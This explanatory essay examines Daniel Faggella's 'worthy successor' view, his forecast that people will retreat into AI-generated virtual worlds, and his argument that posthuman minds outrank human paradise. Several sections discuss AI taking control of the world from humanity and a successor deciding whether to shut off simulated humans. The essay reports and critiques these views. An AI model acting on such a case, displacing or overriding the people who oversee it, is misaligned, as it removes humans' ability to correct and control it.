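# Daniel Faggella on AI-Built Virtual Paradises and the "Worthy Successor"

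## Who is Daniel Faggella, and what does he mean by a "worthy successor"?

Daniel Faggella writes and broadcasts about what artificial intelligence may do to humanity in the long run. He is the founder and chief executive of Emerj, an AI research and publishing firm, and the host of *The Trajectory*, a podcast about intelligence after humans. His central idea is the "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and valuable that one would gladly have it steer the future instead of humanity. A posthuman mind may be a machine or an altered human, as long as its powers or experience are no longer recognisably human.

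Faggella's work mixes forecasts with value judgements, and a reader can accept one and reject the other. He forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across the board, will arrive and that humanity will fade out not long afterwards. He also expects many people to withdraw into AI-generated worlds made to satisfy them. His value judgement is that the most important part of the future is the growth of minds greater than ours. He calls people who settle for satisfying virtual experience "lotus eaters", after the *Odyssey*, and contrasts them with "world eaters", who use the same technology to gain power in the physical world.

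### Emerj and The Trajectory

Faggella came to AI from positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, a path he discussed with the journalist Robert Wright (2026) in *AI After Us*. He later founded Emerj, a firm that tracks where AI earns money or changes the way people work at large banks, drug developers and retailers. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, the technology podcaster John Koetsier says Faggella has interviewed nearly a thousand AI leaders. Faggella concedes that these interviews lend little support to his views on posthuman minds, noting that Emerj's interview with the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs was about banking.

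Faggella told Koetsier that most of the executives he meets will not discuss a posthuman future. Some think it is science fiction. He suspects that others avoid the subject because they want to believe that in twenty years their children will still be water-skiing at the family lake house. This explanation is convenient for Faggella, since it lets him attribute disbelief to discomfort, but he has one good example to support it. Years ago he polled a few dozen researchers on the risks of AI, and Yoshua Bengio, now among the most cited living computer scientists, saw nothing to worry about. Bengio later changed his mind. He told Faggella that the systems he worked with had seemed too stupid to be dangerous, and that he had also resisted the thought that his life's work might help to end humanity.

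On *The Trajectory*, Faggella discusses the subject that his business clients avoid. In the notes to the episode *Joscha Bach*, he sets out the show's three questions: who holds power over AGI and what drives them, what kind of posthuman future we are heading for or ought to head for, and what anyone should do about it. The Worthy Successor interview series opened in July 2024 with The Trajectory's *Nick Bostrom* (2024), an interview with the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Faggella billed the sixth episode, with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, as the last, but the series continued. Its thirtieth episode was *Benjamin Bratton*, an interview with the philosopher of technology about intelligence as a planetary-scale process.

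Faggella's guests on *The Trajectory* do not all share his premises. The physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram appears in an episode whose title asks whether a "successor" exists at all. Separate series cover AGI governance and US-China relations, which both matter a good deal to his views on timing. The interviews build on essays on his own site, especially "A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI", which the show's notes repeatedly recommend.

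### The definition

In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Shaun Sutner quotes Faggella's written definition of a worthy successor as an entity with "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and ..." than the whole human race. The comparison is with all of humanity, including its science and institutions, so a machine that merely outwits any one person does not qualify. The entity must also be better able to survive, so a brilliant system that would perish with its data centre does not qualify either.

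The bracketed word, "subsequently", is the most contentious part. It makes moral value follow from the powers listed before it. On this reading, a being matters more because it can do more and last longer. Many people would first ask whether the being can suffer or enjoy anything, and only then what it can do.

Faggella thinks not every AGI would be a worthy successor, and he told Koetsier that a worthy one will not come automatically. He has in mind something that spreads value through the galaxy as life on Earth has, in his view, built up value since its chemical beginnings. On Sutner's podcast, he described an intelligence that could populate galaxies, perhaps escape into other dimensions, and reach parts of space that humans do not yet understand. He calls this keeping "the torch of life" alight. A machine could in principle spread and survive in all these ways without feeling anything.

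### Sentience and potentia

Feeling does matter in his account, however. He repeatedly mentions two qualities when he explains what he hopes will come after us, and they are easy to confuse.

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel like something, good or bad, such as the pain of a toothache. A thermostat presumably lacks it. If machines without sentience took over the universe, nothing that happened there would matter to any of them. When Faggella compares humans with the molecules from which life began, he measures the difference by how much richer our experience is. He also told Koetsier that devices linking brains to computers may be part of the path to AGI, and that working so close to living neurons might help to make the result "in some degree conscious or sentient". So he thinks sentience is worth securing and does not assume that intelligence automatically brings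 it. Wright and Faggella spent part of their January 2026 conversation on whether sentience matters, and several of Faggella's guests have pressed the same point. His episode with the astronomer Martin Rees is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", which makes consciousness a condition for humans giving way.

Faggella uses the word "potentia", which he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, to mean all the powers by which a living thing persists and acts. A limpet can cling to a rock, graze, and seal itself in when the tide goes out. A crow can fly, remember a face and use a stick to get at food. Humans can practice medicine, law and mathematics, each of which gives them another way to stay alive or change the world. Potentia is broader than intelligence because it also includes senses, bodies and toughness. It has no obvious limit, and a posthuman mind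 might have powers that humans cannot conceive of, just as a crow cannot conceive of a contract.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026), a critic of Faggella's, says that as far as he can tell, potentia means "the spark of life". That phrase loses the idea of degree, because a spark is either there or not, while Faggella speaks of potentia blossoming outwards into the galaxy, which makes sense only if there can be more or less of it.

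A being can have one of the two qualities with little or none of the other. A dog feels pain and delight, so it is sentient, but its potentia is small because it cannot cure its own diseases or leave the planet. A fleet of self-repairing machines could have enormous potentia but no sentience. It would mine asteroids, copy itself, outlast every disaster and solve any engineering problem it met, without experiencing anything. The fleet does well under the written definition, since it exceeds humanity in capability and survival, and moral value is supposed to follow. But it would be a poor successor judged by the hope for conscious AI that Faggella expressed to Koetsier. The short definition does not settle which consideration takes priority, and this matters because engineers can test for capability far more easily than for experience.

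### Why a tool is not enough

Faggella uses a grid to sort out where people stand. Its columns show the future a person hopes for, and its rows show the way of getting there. He offers it as a guide to conversation and warns against treating any square as a permanent identity. The placements in the table are his own, as he gave them to Koetsier.

| | Preservation: create nothing beyond humanity | Progression: enhanced humans, with AI mostly as a tool | Ascension: intelligence rises well past humanity |
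|---|---|---|---|
| **Controlled:** strict national and international rules | A1: Roman Yampolskiy, at the border with A2 | A2 | A3 |
| **Collaborative:** treaties and shared institutions | B1 | B2: Bengio | B3: Faggella |
| **Open:** no regulation | C1 | C2 | C3 |

The idea of AI as a lasting tool belongs in the middle column. People there may welcome brain implants and even very strong AI, provided that human identity and values stay at the core and the machines help us learn and explore the galaxy. Faggella thinks this stops too soon, and he argues mainly from evolutionary history. Humans descend from fish that grew legs, the fish from simple cells, and the cells from what he calls wiggling amino acids. Our lives are far richer than anything at the start of that sequence, and presumably, he says, as much richness lies beyond us as between us and the amino acids. He concludes that we should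 hope intelligence advances beyond us, as it once advanced beyond the fish. Keeping AI as a human tool forever would stop that advance at our own level.

The history is sound, but the conclusion also rests on two assumptions that history can't prove. The first, implied by "presumably", is that minds can keep growing richer without limit because they have grown richer so far. The second is that richness of experience is good no matter who has it. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and a friend of Faggella's, rejects the second assumption outright. As Faggella reports his view, the survival of human beings and their descendants is what matters, and a mind as far above us as we are above earthworms would add nothing of value, however rich its experiences.

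Faggella also argues from competence. We do not ask goldfinches or woodlice to set policy on criminal law or sewers, and no society could run if we did. He expects to compare in much the same way with planet-sized computers a billion times faster and more creative than he is. He finds the idea of merging with such minds "sparkling and lovely", and would like to take part, but he suspects that people who count on it are clinging to a childlike belief in their own specialness. The argument from competence works better as a forecast than as a moral argument. It gives a reason to expect that humans will lose their say, but it does not settle whether they should, since a sewer scheme can harm a goldfinch even if the goldfinch could not have designed a better one.

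Joe Carlsmith, who writes on the philosophy of AI safety and was a guest in the same series, also takes the long view but doesn't accept that something other than humanity must carry growth forward. The Trajectory's notes present his "successor" as a civilisation that grows wiser, with AI as a set of tools for clearer thinking. Carlsmith and Faggella both want the future to be better than the present, but they disagree about whether humanity can be what improves.

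### How soon, and on what terms

Faggella ultimately wants to reach the ascension column, but he told Koetsier that he is not trying to get there tomorrow. He said it may make sense to stay in B2 "for a little while", with treaties between nations, and with AI still largely serving humans. He fears an arms race in which developers would take "the first thing that smells like strong AI", run it on as many chips as they could buy, and trust that something valuable would come out. Faggella sees no reason why it should. The resulting AI might displace humanity and then do nothing of value, which would waste both human and artificial intelligence.

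He also wants to avoid a cruel ending for the people who are alive when it happens. In his conversation with Sutner, he treated the fading of humanity as the likely outcome of AGI and said the bigger question was how it would happen: "Is it friendly? Is it bad?" He doubted that people would have much control, but thought they might at least try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out". That doubt seems to conflict with his call for coordination and forethought, unless people can shape events before AGI exists but hardly at all afterwards. In that case, nearly everything depends on the time that remains. When Koetsier looked ahead to the next five to thirty years, Faggella replied that we may have only two or three. He also thought that ChatGPT had not shaken people enough, and that it would take a bigger shock to make them face the risks.

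This caution complicates the label "successionist", which commentators now use and which Wright also raised with him. Broadly, successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place as the leading form of intelligence. Faggella holds this view on the condition that the AI is worthy. A narrower definition fits him less well. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, for whom successionists hold that AI is our rightful heir and that it is wrong to keep the machines down, even if handing over the world means human extinction. Faggella accepts that a worthy AI would inherit the world, and he expects humanity to fade. But he would hold AI back for a time, by international agreement, until there is reason to think it is worthy.

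Torres objects that the term hides a larger group of people who reject succession by AI but still want posthumans to replace our species, so long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Faggella does not belong to that group either, because he has doubts about merging. "Cosmism" describes him better. The word has an older history in Russian philosophy, but in this debate it means the view that the growth of mind and value in the universe matters more than keeping humanity as it is. A cosmist can favour delay, regulation and kindness to living people, as Faggella does, without treating the survival of the species as the final goal.

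Faggella told Koetsier that the best people alive today could ask for might be to have their minds uploaded into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware and live through a trillion years of bliss in perhaps six hours of Earth time. He calls this charity, and it would last only until the greater intelligence found something "actually productive" to do with the hardware. He hopes human minds will end in simulated paradise, even though he places the great moral good in minds beyond our own. This leaves open how much human lives spent in virtual bliss are worth if the successor matters most.

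## Why does he expect people to move into AI-built virtual worlds?

Faggella expects people to start moving into simulated worlds long before any greater intelligence offers them one as charity. He thinks they will go voluntarily, in small steps, each of which meets some need a little better than whatever they relied on before. He calls this movement the "great virtual escape" and predicts it with some regret.

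Faggella made the case most fully in a 2022 essay for Emerj on human drives. It opens with a Reddit thread in which people said what they really wanted at that moment. One wanted a pizza, another a girlfriend, another $100 billion in cash, and someone whose father had died ten days earlier wanted him back. Faggella argues that none of them, not even the person who lost their father, wants the thing they asked for. He says they want to satisfy a need, and they name the best way they know to do it.

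Faggella sorts human needs roughly as the psychologist Abraham Maslow did, from food and safety up through love and esteem to the fulfilment of one's abilities. In his view, these needs stay much the same over the centuries, but the things people want in order to meet them change. Our great-great-grandparents might have asked for a donkey or a larger ice box, and he thinks our own wishes will look just as comical in a few decades.

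He then argues that people adopt a faster way to get what they want when one appears, even if they had sworn they never would. Many who once saw no use for a mobile phone now carry one, and many who had no interest in buying things online now shop almost entirely on Amazon. He expects people to abandon today's refusals too, including "I would never report to an artificial intelligence manager."

These examples are not enough to support his prediction. A shopper who switches to Amazon still gets a real kettle, and a mobile phone still connects the caller with a real friend. Both technologies gave people a quicker way to get something real, but Faggella predicts that people will give up the real thing for the feeling it provides. Pornography and video games, which he also cites, are better precedents for that.

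Faggella also claims that AI and virtual reality, and eventually devices that connect to the brain, will satisfy needs better than the physical world can. In a follow-up, Emerj's *Generative AI and Human Reward Systems*, he describes ordinary life as "hit or miss", since a television show may fail to entertain and music may fail to quiet the mind before sleep. A system that had data on its user's tastes and could measure their pulse or brain waves would keep adjusting the scene until it had the desired effect. Faggella calls this closing the human reward circuit. As a warning, he cites the Australian jewel beetle, whose males tried to mate with brown beer bottles because the colour and texture triggered their instincts so strongly.

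He concludes that people will withdraw into worlds with an "audience of one". Because people's reward circuits differ, a world that fits one user perfectly will fit others less well, so he expects solitary experience to become the norm, with software in place of human friends. He calls these worlds personal universes, a term he takes from Yampolskiy. In Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly*, he adds two terms of his own. "Programmatically generated everything" is a condition in which computers house and produce whatever people work for, love or hate. The "husk" is a stage of the posthuman transition in which a large share of people in rich countries spend most of their time plugged in, at the mercy of whoever controls the substrate, the physical computers that run their worlds.

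Faggella's prediction that people will be alone in their virtual worlds is harder to defend than his prediction that they will move into them. People can value an experience because others share it. Faggella observes that some young men find winning honours in the game Fortnite more fulfilling than starting a business, but they win those honours against other people. The philosopher David Chalmers also foresees a great migration into virtual worlds, perhaps over centuries, and *Masters of the Metaverse* pairs his forecast with a platform where billions of people meet to trade and play. Faggella needs to show that people will come to prefer generated company, and his argument from differing tastes does not show this.

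### Romantic love in three phases

Faggella discusses three needs, for novelty, romantic love and achievement, and predicts the same timetable for each. Love is the best test case, because parts of the technology already exist and another person seems essential to love.

Faggella's first phase, which ends in 2025, consists of technological "attempts at satisfaction". Dating sites get better at matching people, and companies sell sex robots, suits that simulate touch and the first AI personalities. He thought better matching might help a little but expected the rest to feel hollow.

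Faggella predicts that technology will approximate satisfaction between 2025 and 2035. People will use a headset and a touch suit to meet AI-generated companions that learn and grow with them. Drugs will dull some of the pain of loneliness, and AI will be a better confidant than nearly any human. But he expects this to satisfy only people who want to avoid the trouble of real relationships, and to be "a sad grey area for most".

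Faggella expects direct satisfaction to arrive between 2035 and 2055. A brain-machine interface would either give users love affairs they cannot tell from real ones or stimulate the brain circuits that romantic love activates. The companion would have no malice or needs of its own, and users would no longer suffer heartbreak. He expects "huge swaths of society", especially young men, to choose this over real life.

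He puts a question mark at the end of every phase, and the dates do not quite fit together. He writes that by 2035 younger generations will see no difference between real and digital experience, but the unsatisfying middle phase is supposed to end that same year. Either young people will be content with something that leaves most people sad, or real and digital experience will not merge until the brain implants arrive.

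### Why a perfect world would still disappoint

Faggella includes implants in his forecast because he doubts that virtual worlds alone can keep anyone happy. People tend to get used to good fortune and drift back to their usual mood, which is known as the hedonic treadmill. He points out that people in rich countries live like gods compared with their ancestors, yet depression and suicide remain common. A perfect simulated Rome would lose its appeal, as the real one does. Its inhabitants would eventually decide that their brains were the problem and turn to drugs or implants that change mood directly.

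People could move into virtual worlds that fail to make them happy, because a new technology only has to be more appealing than the old one when people choose between them. Someone who reaches for a phone in a dull minute is not considering whether the habit will make their year better.

But the remedy also weakens the case for virtual worlds. If a device can produce lasting contentment by stimulating the right circuits, the user no longer needs a simulated world. Faggella partly concedes this when he writes that such stimulation "may or may not involve accompanying audio/video media". People could then leave virtual worlds after a few decades for something closer to a drug without a hangover. Faggella's reason for keeping the simulation is that people would want learning and curiosity from their simulated love affairs as well as bliss. But this fits poorly with his starting point, because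 someone who wants to learn wants to find out what is true, and a feeling of discovery would not be enough.

### How the dates are holding up

As of December 2026, the first phase is over and the second has begun. Faggella's best prediction was about entertainment. In an interview that Emerj (2022) released in October 2022, he discussed the future of media with Aditya Ramesh, the creator of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. Ramesh imagined a version of TikTok that would generate its videos from scratch to hold people's attention, but hoped the technology would serve users better than that. Faggella later called such a platform "literally inevitable". In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of AI-generated video. The feeds were less solitary than he expected, since users made clips and shared them with one another.

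Many people have also tried AI companions. Nearly one in five American adults have had romantic exchanges with chatbots, according to a survey cited in Kronika's *Love in the Age of Its Digital Reproducibility* (2025). Many people would have thought this pathetic ten years earlier, so the figure fits Faggella's claim that refusals weaken quickly. It does not establish his stronger prediction, made in 2022, that within two or three years many people would prefer an AI's companionship to a human friend's. The figure includes everyone who has tried such an exchange, even once as a joke, and doesn't measure how many have given up on human partners.

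Faggella predicted that AI-generated virtual reality would arrive between 2025 and 2035. An early form appeared in August 2025, when Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, a system that turns a written description into a scene the user can move around in for a few minutes. However, Genie 3 produced its worlds for an ordinary screen, and it did not read the user's pulse or adjust the scenery to their mood.

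Headsets have done worse than chatbot romance. The Hedgehog Review (2024) notes that Meta's virtual reality division lost billions of dollars in its early years, and that a virtual party funded by the European Union at a cost of nearly €400,000 reportedly drew five guests. The same article says people may be hesitating only briefly before they rush in. But chatbot romance spread without headsets or touch suits. People seem willing to form attachments through plain text on a phone, which supports Faggella's claim about need but weakens his claim that people will want total immersion.

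The third phase depends on technology that barely exists. Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, put its first device into a person in January 2024. The device reads brain signals so that paralysed people can control a computer by thought. Faggella's forecast requires a device that writes whole experiences into the brain, which is much harder. According to The Point, Chalmers expects that within a century engineers will build virtual realities indistinguishable from the ordinary world. Faggella expects them by about 2055. Other forecasters share his expectations for the nearer term. Watson (2025), in *By 2035, Supernormal Stimuli Engineered to Trigger Humans*, predicts companions calibrated to each person's psychological needs within ten years. Her agreement adds only a little support, because she is extrapolating from the same social media trends.

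### What Japan can show

Faggella cites Japan as evidence that the escape has already started, and describes the country as the front of the train. In *Substrate Monopoly*, he points to its falling birth rates, lack of interest in dating, recluses known as hikikomori, and high suicide rate. He sees these as one pattern, in which countries grow rich without gaining meaning and unhappy people look for gratification on screens.

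His figures on dating come from what he calls a recent study, in which 30% of 2,706 men and 26% of 2,570 women said they were not looking for a relationship. The sample sizes and percentages match the results for unmarried people aged 18 to 34 in the Japanese government's 2015 National Fertility Survey. So the figures leave out anyone who had already married, and they were about eight years old when he used them. More than eight in ten of the same respondents said they intended to marry one day. The survey also did not show that those who weren't looking had chosen games or pornography instead, a link Faggella makes himself.

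*Substrate Monopoly* gives a reported figure of over a million recluses, while Faggella speaks of "millions" in *Balancing productivity and escapism in the age of AI & VR*, an article for TechRadar. The lower figure is better, since a survey that Japan's Cabinet Office published in 2023 led to an estimate of about 1.46 million people aged 15 to 64, including people who go out to the corner shop or for a hobby. Faggella calls the recluses mostly male, but women slightly outnumbered men in the survey's older group. Many had withdrawn after losing a job or during the pandemic. People who stay at home for such reasons may well play games all day, but the games need not have caused their withdrawal.

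The other two trends have the wrong timing. Japan's birth rate fell below the level that keeps a population steady in the mid-1970s, before home video games had spread. Suicides fell from about 34,000 in 2003 to about 20,000 in 2019, while smartphones and online games became part of daily life. The rate was still high for a rich country, but if growing misery were driving people into virtual worlds, one would expect suicides to rise. Faggella's American example has a similar problem. He links video games to the number of men aged 25 to 54 who have left the workforce, but the share of these men in the workforce began falling in the 1950s.

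Japan's recluses are evidence that a sizeable minority can live for years with little human contact, and that screens make such a life easier to bear, but not that people find it satisfying. Faggella himself says the recluses are often depressed, and he treats their games as a crude forerunner of AI-built worlds. His forecast therefore depends on how good those worlds will be, and we can learn little about that from today's recluses.

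### Would people plug in?

The bereaved person on Reddit is the hardest case for Faggella's first premise. Suppose a company sold a simulated father so convincing that the customer would never notice the difference and would forget having bought him. If people want only to have their needs satisfied, this would give the person everything they asked for. But most of us would say that the father is still dead. Children love the parents themselves, even if evolution explains why.

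The philosopher Robert Nozick posed a general version of this test in 1974. In the passage reprinted in The American Conservative's *Lotus Eaters & The Experience Machine*, he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired. A user would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank. Nozick thought we would refuse to use it, and he took this as proof that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. Church Life Journal emphasises that we also want contact with a deeper reality.

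Later experiments made the refusal look less principled. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked American students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could now stay or leave. Among those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% chose to stay. So did 50% of those told that they were really rich artists in Monaco, and 46% of those told nothing about their real lives. If people were strongly attached to reality, nearly everyone in the last two groups should have chosen to leave. De Brigard concluded that people are largely attached to the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

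In a further study, published in 2014, Dan Weijers, also a philosopher, found that 84% of students turned down the machine in its usual form, but many gave reasons that Nozick's story was meant to exclude, such as the fear that the machine would break down. Weijers then had students choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, so that neither option was the familiar one. Their answers split almost evenly.

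Neither experiment supports Faggella's claim that people want only to satisfy their needs. About half of De Brigard's students would have left a life they knew for a reality they knew nothing about, which would be a strange choice if they cared only about satisfaction. But Faggella's forecast doesn't depend on so broad a claim. If even a third of people would accept a good enough simulation, the great virtual escape would still be one of the largest changes in human history.

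Faggella can also reply that what people say in advance is a poor guide to what they will do, since they said no to mobile phones too. De Brigard's result strengthens this reply because it suggests how the change could happen. Entering Nozick's machine means leaving a familiar life all at once, and people balk at that. Nobody will face that choice if the move takes thirty years, since each new device will be only a small departure from a life that is already partly virtual. By the end, people would be used to the simulation, and leaving it would be the abrupt change.

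The reply can too easily explain away any refusal. Some refusals last. People who could have had a far more convenient life still keep dogs and climb mountains. Faggella grants that old technologies such as vinyl records keep a following, but he treats them as niches. The fair test is what people do once good simulations are cheap and common, and that test has hardly begun.

Faggella includes himself in this prediction. Near the end of the 2022 essay, he lists things that are precious to him, including a walk in the sun under the trees, a glass of wine with close friends, and reading Montaigne and Emerson. He expects to give them up within his lifetime, because a generated forest will refresh him more than a real one and generated companions will help him more than many of the people he loves. He finds it disturbing that he will do this by choice. But if he had only ever wanted the satisfaction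 these things bring, and the machine will bring more of it, he would have nothing to mourn.

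## Why does he rank virtual paradise below the growth of greater minds?

Faggella has two arguments for this ranking. The first is that people who withdraw into bliss leave control of the world to whoever runs the machines. The second is that posthuman minds could have far richer experiences and greater abilities than any contented human. A reader can accept the first argument and still think that a happy human life is as good as anything the future could hold.

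### Lotus eaters and world eaters

Faggella's essay "Lotus Eaters and World Eaters" borrows an image from the *Odyssey*, in which some of Odysseus's sailors eat the lotus and lose all wish to go home. They feel no harm from it, and they weep when he drags them back to the ships. As reconstructed from Faggella's Emerj essays and interviews, lotus eaters use AI and virtual reality to feel the way they want to feel, while world eaters use the same tools to gain wealth, knowledge or power in the physical world.

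World eaters and lotus eaters may use the same headset. Faggella told Koetsier that he would like his Boston office to become a medieval castle with a dragon flying past the window. He also wanted a bright sky, because night was falling and he had three or four hours of work left. An engineer who designs a turbine in that castle is a world eater, since someone can build the turbine, while a player who spends the evening fighting the dragon is a lotus eater.

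Many people would fit both groups on the same day, and some are hard to place, such as the video game streamers Faggella mentions, who earn real money from virtual play. The contrast works better for whole societies. Nayef Al-Rodhan, who heads a programme on geopolitics at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, has argued that enhanced humans are nearly inevitable because the advantages, including military ones, are too great to give up. Emerj cites him with approval. If he is right, a small group that uses AI to gain power will outcompete a much larger group that uses it for pleasure, and will set the terms on which the larger group lives.

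### Who would own the substrate?

Faggella develops the argument from power in Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly* (2023). He predicts that for the rest of this century, all competition between the strongest nations and organisations will be about control of the substrate, the physical computers that run virtual worlds. Somebody has to own and guard these computers, and once people work, love and play on them, he writes, whoever controls them "effectively controls human destiny".

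"All competition" is too strong, since countries will go on fighting over the land, electricity and water that data centres need. But the core of the argument is sound. An ordinary landlord can evict a tenant, but the owner of a virtual world could also change what the tenant sees and hears. If the system read brain signals, the owner would know how the tenant reacted and could keep adjusting the world until the tenant stopped wanting to complain.

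Faggella sorts the competitors for this control into five kinds.

| Competitor | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure developers | Everyone needs their hardware, as gold miners needed shovels | They seldom own the data or models on their machines |
| Developers of core AGI models | High costs keep most rivals out | Open-source rivals catch up, and users come through other firms' products |
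| End-user companies, such as Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok | They control how people get online and can afford to run at a loss | They still need models and hardware |
| Governments | They have armies, surveillance and the law | They lack AI talent, and regulation is slow and blunt |
| Intergovernmental organisations | They can bring many countries behind one rule | Countries rarely agree, and critics see these bodies as extensions of US power |

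He thinks the end-user companies are best placed. He argues that people will go wherever best satisfies their drives and will not care whose hardware provides it. His example of these companies' power is Apple, which used its privacy settings to restrict what Meta could learn about iPhone owners. He still expects such companies to share control with the firms that build the models. He also imagines a defence agency taking over a leading developer through a contract it "could not refuse".

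Some parts of Faggella's ranking have held up better than others. He thought OpenAI was in a weak position partly because people needed a browser to reach ChatGPT, but the company released its own browser in October 2025. He also relied on a warning in a leaked Google memo that open-source developers would soon erase the big laboratories' lead, but in December 2026 the best open models are still some months behind. Google never fitted in one row of the table, because it designs chips, trains models and owns the world's most popular browser. A company that controls every stage is closer to the monopoly he fears than any one of his five competitors.

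It is less clear that refusing virtual paradise would protect anyone. A farmer who never puts on a headset owns no more of a data centre than a neighbour who wears one all day. The farmer can still act outside the system, for instance by joining a strike or cutting a cable, but this matters only if enough other people can too. So the argument gives a society good reason to worry about mass withdrawal into virtual worlds, but it gives each person very little reason to stay out.

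### Votes from inside the machine

Faggella's proposals in *Substrate Monopoly* are mostly about sharing control. He wants AGI policy to be global, with a larger role for intergovernmental organisations and an effort to offset the advantages of totalitarian states. His model is the global minimum tax, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, organised and 138 countries endorsed. He admits that a similar regime for AI would be slow and would punish the biggest firms, but he accepts those drawbacks as necessary to bring governments together.

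He also wants virtual worlds to mark clearly which characters are human and which are artificial. He takes another idea from ancient Greek theatres, where citizens watched plays and held assemblies. He imagines a virtual equivalent, which he calls utopian, in which ordinary people from around the world serve as jurors for the International Criminal Court or vote to veto decisions by bodies such as the United Nations.

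These ideas would give lotus eaters a say without making them leave their worlds. But a vote limits the owner of the substrate only if somebody outside can count it and enforce the result. A company that generates everything a voter sees could sway the election without tampering with the ballots. Public ownership of some of the hardware, or a legal right to leave with one's data, would address this more directly. Faggella proposes neither.

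He adds that AGI should serve *Homo sapiens* until we are ready to "hand over the baton", but he does not explain who would decide that we were ready, or how. After the handover, even world eaters would have no more control than lotus eaters, because the successor would run the substrate. The argument from power, which faults paradise for the loss of control, therefore applies to succession too. Faggella needs a separate reason to welcome succession, and he finds one in the worth of the minds that would take over.

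### Could greater minds be worth more?

Faggella's argument from value draws on the same evolutionary history as his argument against keeping AI as a tool. He told Koetsier that the planet-sized computers he imagines would also surpass him in qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the taste of coffee. He regards the rise of such minds as "the great moral good". In his view, people content with virtual pleasures would settle for a tiny part of what experience could become.

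This ranking depends on machines being able to feel. If they can't, one person eating ice cream in a simulation is worth more than a galaxy full of machines. Nobody has a reliable test for feeling, because a chatbot trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Emerj cites the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient after long conversations with it, while Google had access to the same conversations and disagreed.

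A defender of Faggella could answer that certainty is unnecessary. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the successor is sentient, but that it would have a million times as much valuable experience as humanity if it were. Its expected value would still be ten thousand times ours. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it hardly justifies hurrying. Humanity could still build the successor after a century of research into consciousness, whereas it might never get the world back after handing it to unfeeling machines.

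Even a sentient successor would have to be worth more than the people it replaced. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on moral standing, explains that if sentience is central to moral standing, the interests of AI systems might outweigh human interests, and ethics might have to give humanity a much lower priority. That is close to Faggella's conclusion, and it does not depend on his idea of potentia. But the review raises the same possibility for insects, whose interests might outweigh ours because there are so many of them. If numbers can be decisive, a vast population of contented humans or insects might be worth more than one greater mind.

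Faggella needs richness to count for more than numbers, so he needs a way to compare experiences in different minds. His comparison between humans and amino acids is easy because amino acids feel nothing. Comparing two minds that both feel is much harder. If a computer thinks a million times faster than a person, one minute of its joy might count as one minute or as nearly two years. A mind that can distinguish a billion colours may not enjoy a sunset more than a child does.

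The philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. He was confident that nobody who had enjoyed poetry would trade it for the life of a satisfied pig. No one can yet compare human and posthuman life this way, because no one has lived both. An enhanced person who remembered ordinary life might one day be a fair judge, though the enhancement might also have changed what that person cared about. Until such a judge exists, Faggella's ranking is a reasonable guess.

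His own picture of paradise makes the ranking even harder to defend. He told Koetsier that the simulated lives would contain "post-human bliss", a thousand times greater than falling in love or writing Shakespeare's best sonnet, and in directions for which we have no words. Someone who lived like that for a trillion years would be posthuman in experience, even without any power over the physical world. If rich experience is what matters, such a person might rank as high as the successor. The two clearly differ only in potentia, the range of a being's powers.

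### Is perception all that matters?

Faggella's 2022 essay for Emerj makes it hard for him to rely on potentia. In it, he expects people to satisfy their needs less and less through the world of atoms and more and more through "the only world that has ever really 'mattered' in the first place: Perception". If perception is all that matters, a lotus eater with perfect experiences lacks nothing, and a world eater's new power station is good only for the experiences it makes possible. It would also follow that a machine's capability cannot give it moral value unless the machine perceives something, which contradicts Faggella's written definition of a worthy successor, quoted by Sutner.

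He could reply that he was describing what motivates people. The sentence comes in a passage about why people adopt new technology, and he put "mattered" in quotation marks. On this reading, people have always chased good experiences, but it does not follow that good experiences are the only thing worth having.

His better reply accepts that only experience matters but denies that it has to be human. Greater minds could then be worth more because they would experience more. Capability would matter too, because it would help minds produce experience and keep it safe. A simulated paradise cannot repair its own power supply or deflect an asteroid, so somebody has to do this work. A mind that could also settle other star systems would protect far more experience than one that stayed in its own.

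This version is consistent and, for many readers, more attractive than the original. But to adopt it, Faggella would have to make sentience a strict condition for a worthy successor and stop giving moral credit to power alone. The successor would also need a good reason to close a paradise full of happy people, because their happiness would count too.

### What would paradise cost?

The successor would have such a reason if human paradise used up resources that greater minds needed. Suppose ten billion people live in simulated worlds and each life takes 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Together they would need 2 × 10^11 watts, or roughly one part in two quadrillion of the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If each life needed a thousand times as much power, the total would still be only about one part in two trillion.

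These figures assume that someone has learned to collect sunlight in space on an enormous scale. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts from all sources. Paradise would need 1% of that total by the lower estimate and ten times the total by the higher one. So during the early decades of a transition, simulated people and growing machine minds could well compete for the same power stations.

Faggella's version, in which each person gets a trillion years of bliss in six hours, needs more power while it runs. If each mind uses 20 watts at normal speed, a trillion years of experience takes about 6 × 10^20 joules. Giving this to ten billion people would use the Sun's entire output for less than five hours, or for about six months at the higher energy estimate. A successor with billions of years ahead of it could easily accept that delay.

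If the simulated population kept doubling, it would need more than the Sun's entire power output after 41 doublings, using the higher estimate of power per person. If its numbers were limited, though, paradise and expansion could coexist. Faggella and a defender of paradise would then disagree about which of the two is the purpose of the future, who should be in charge, and whether the successor would keep the computers on.

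### What would become of us?

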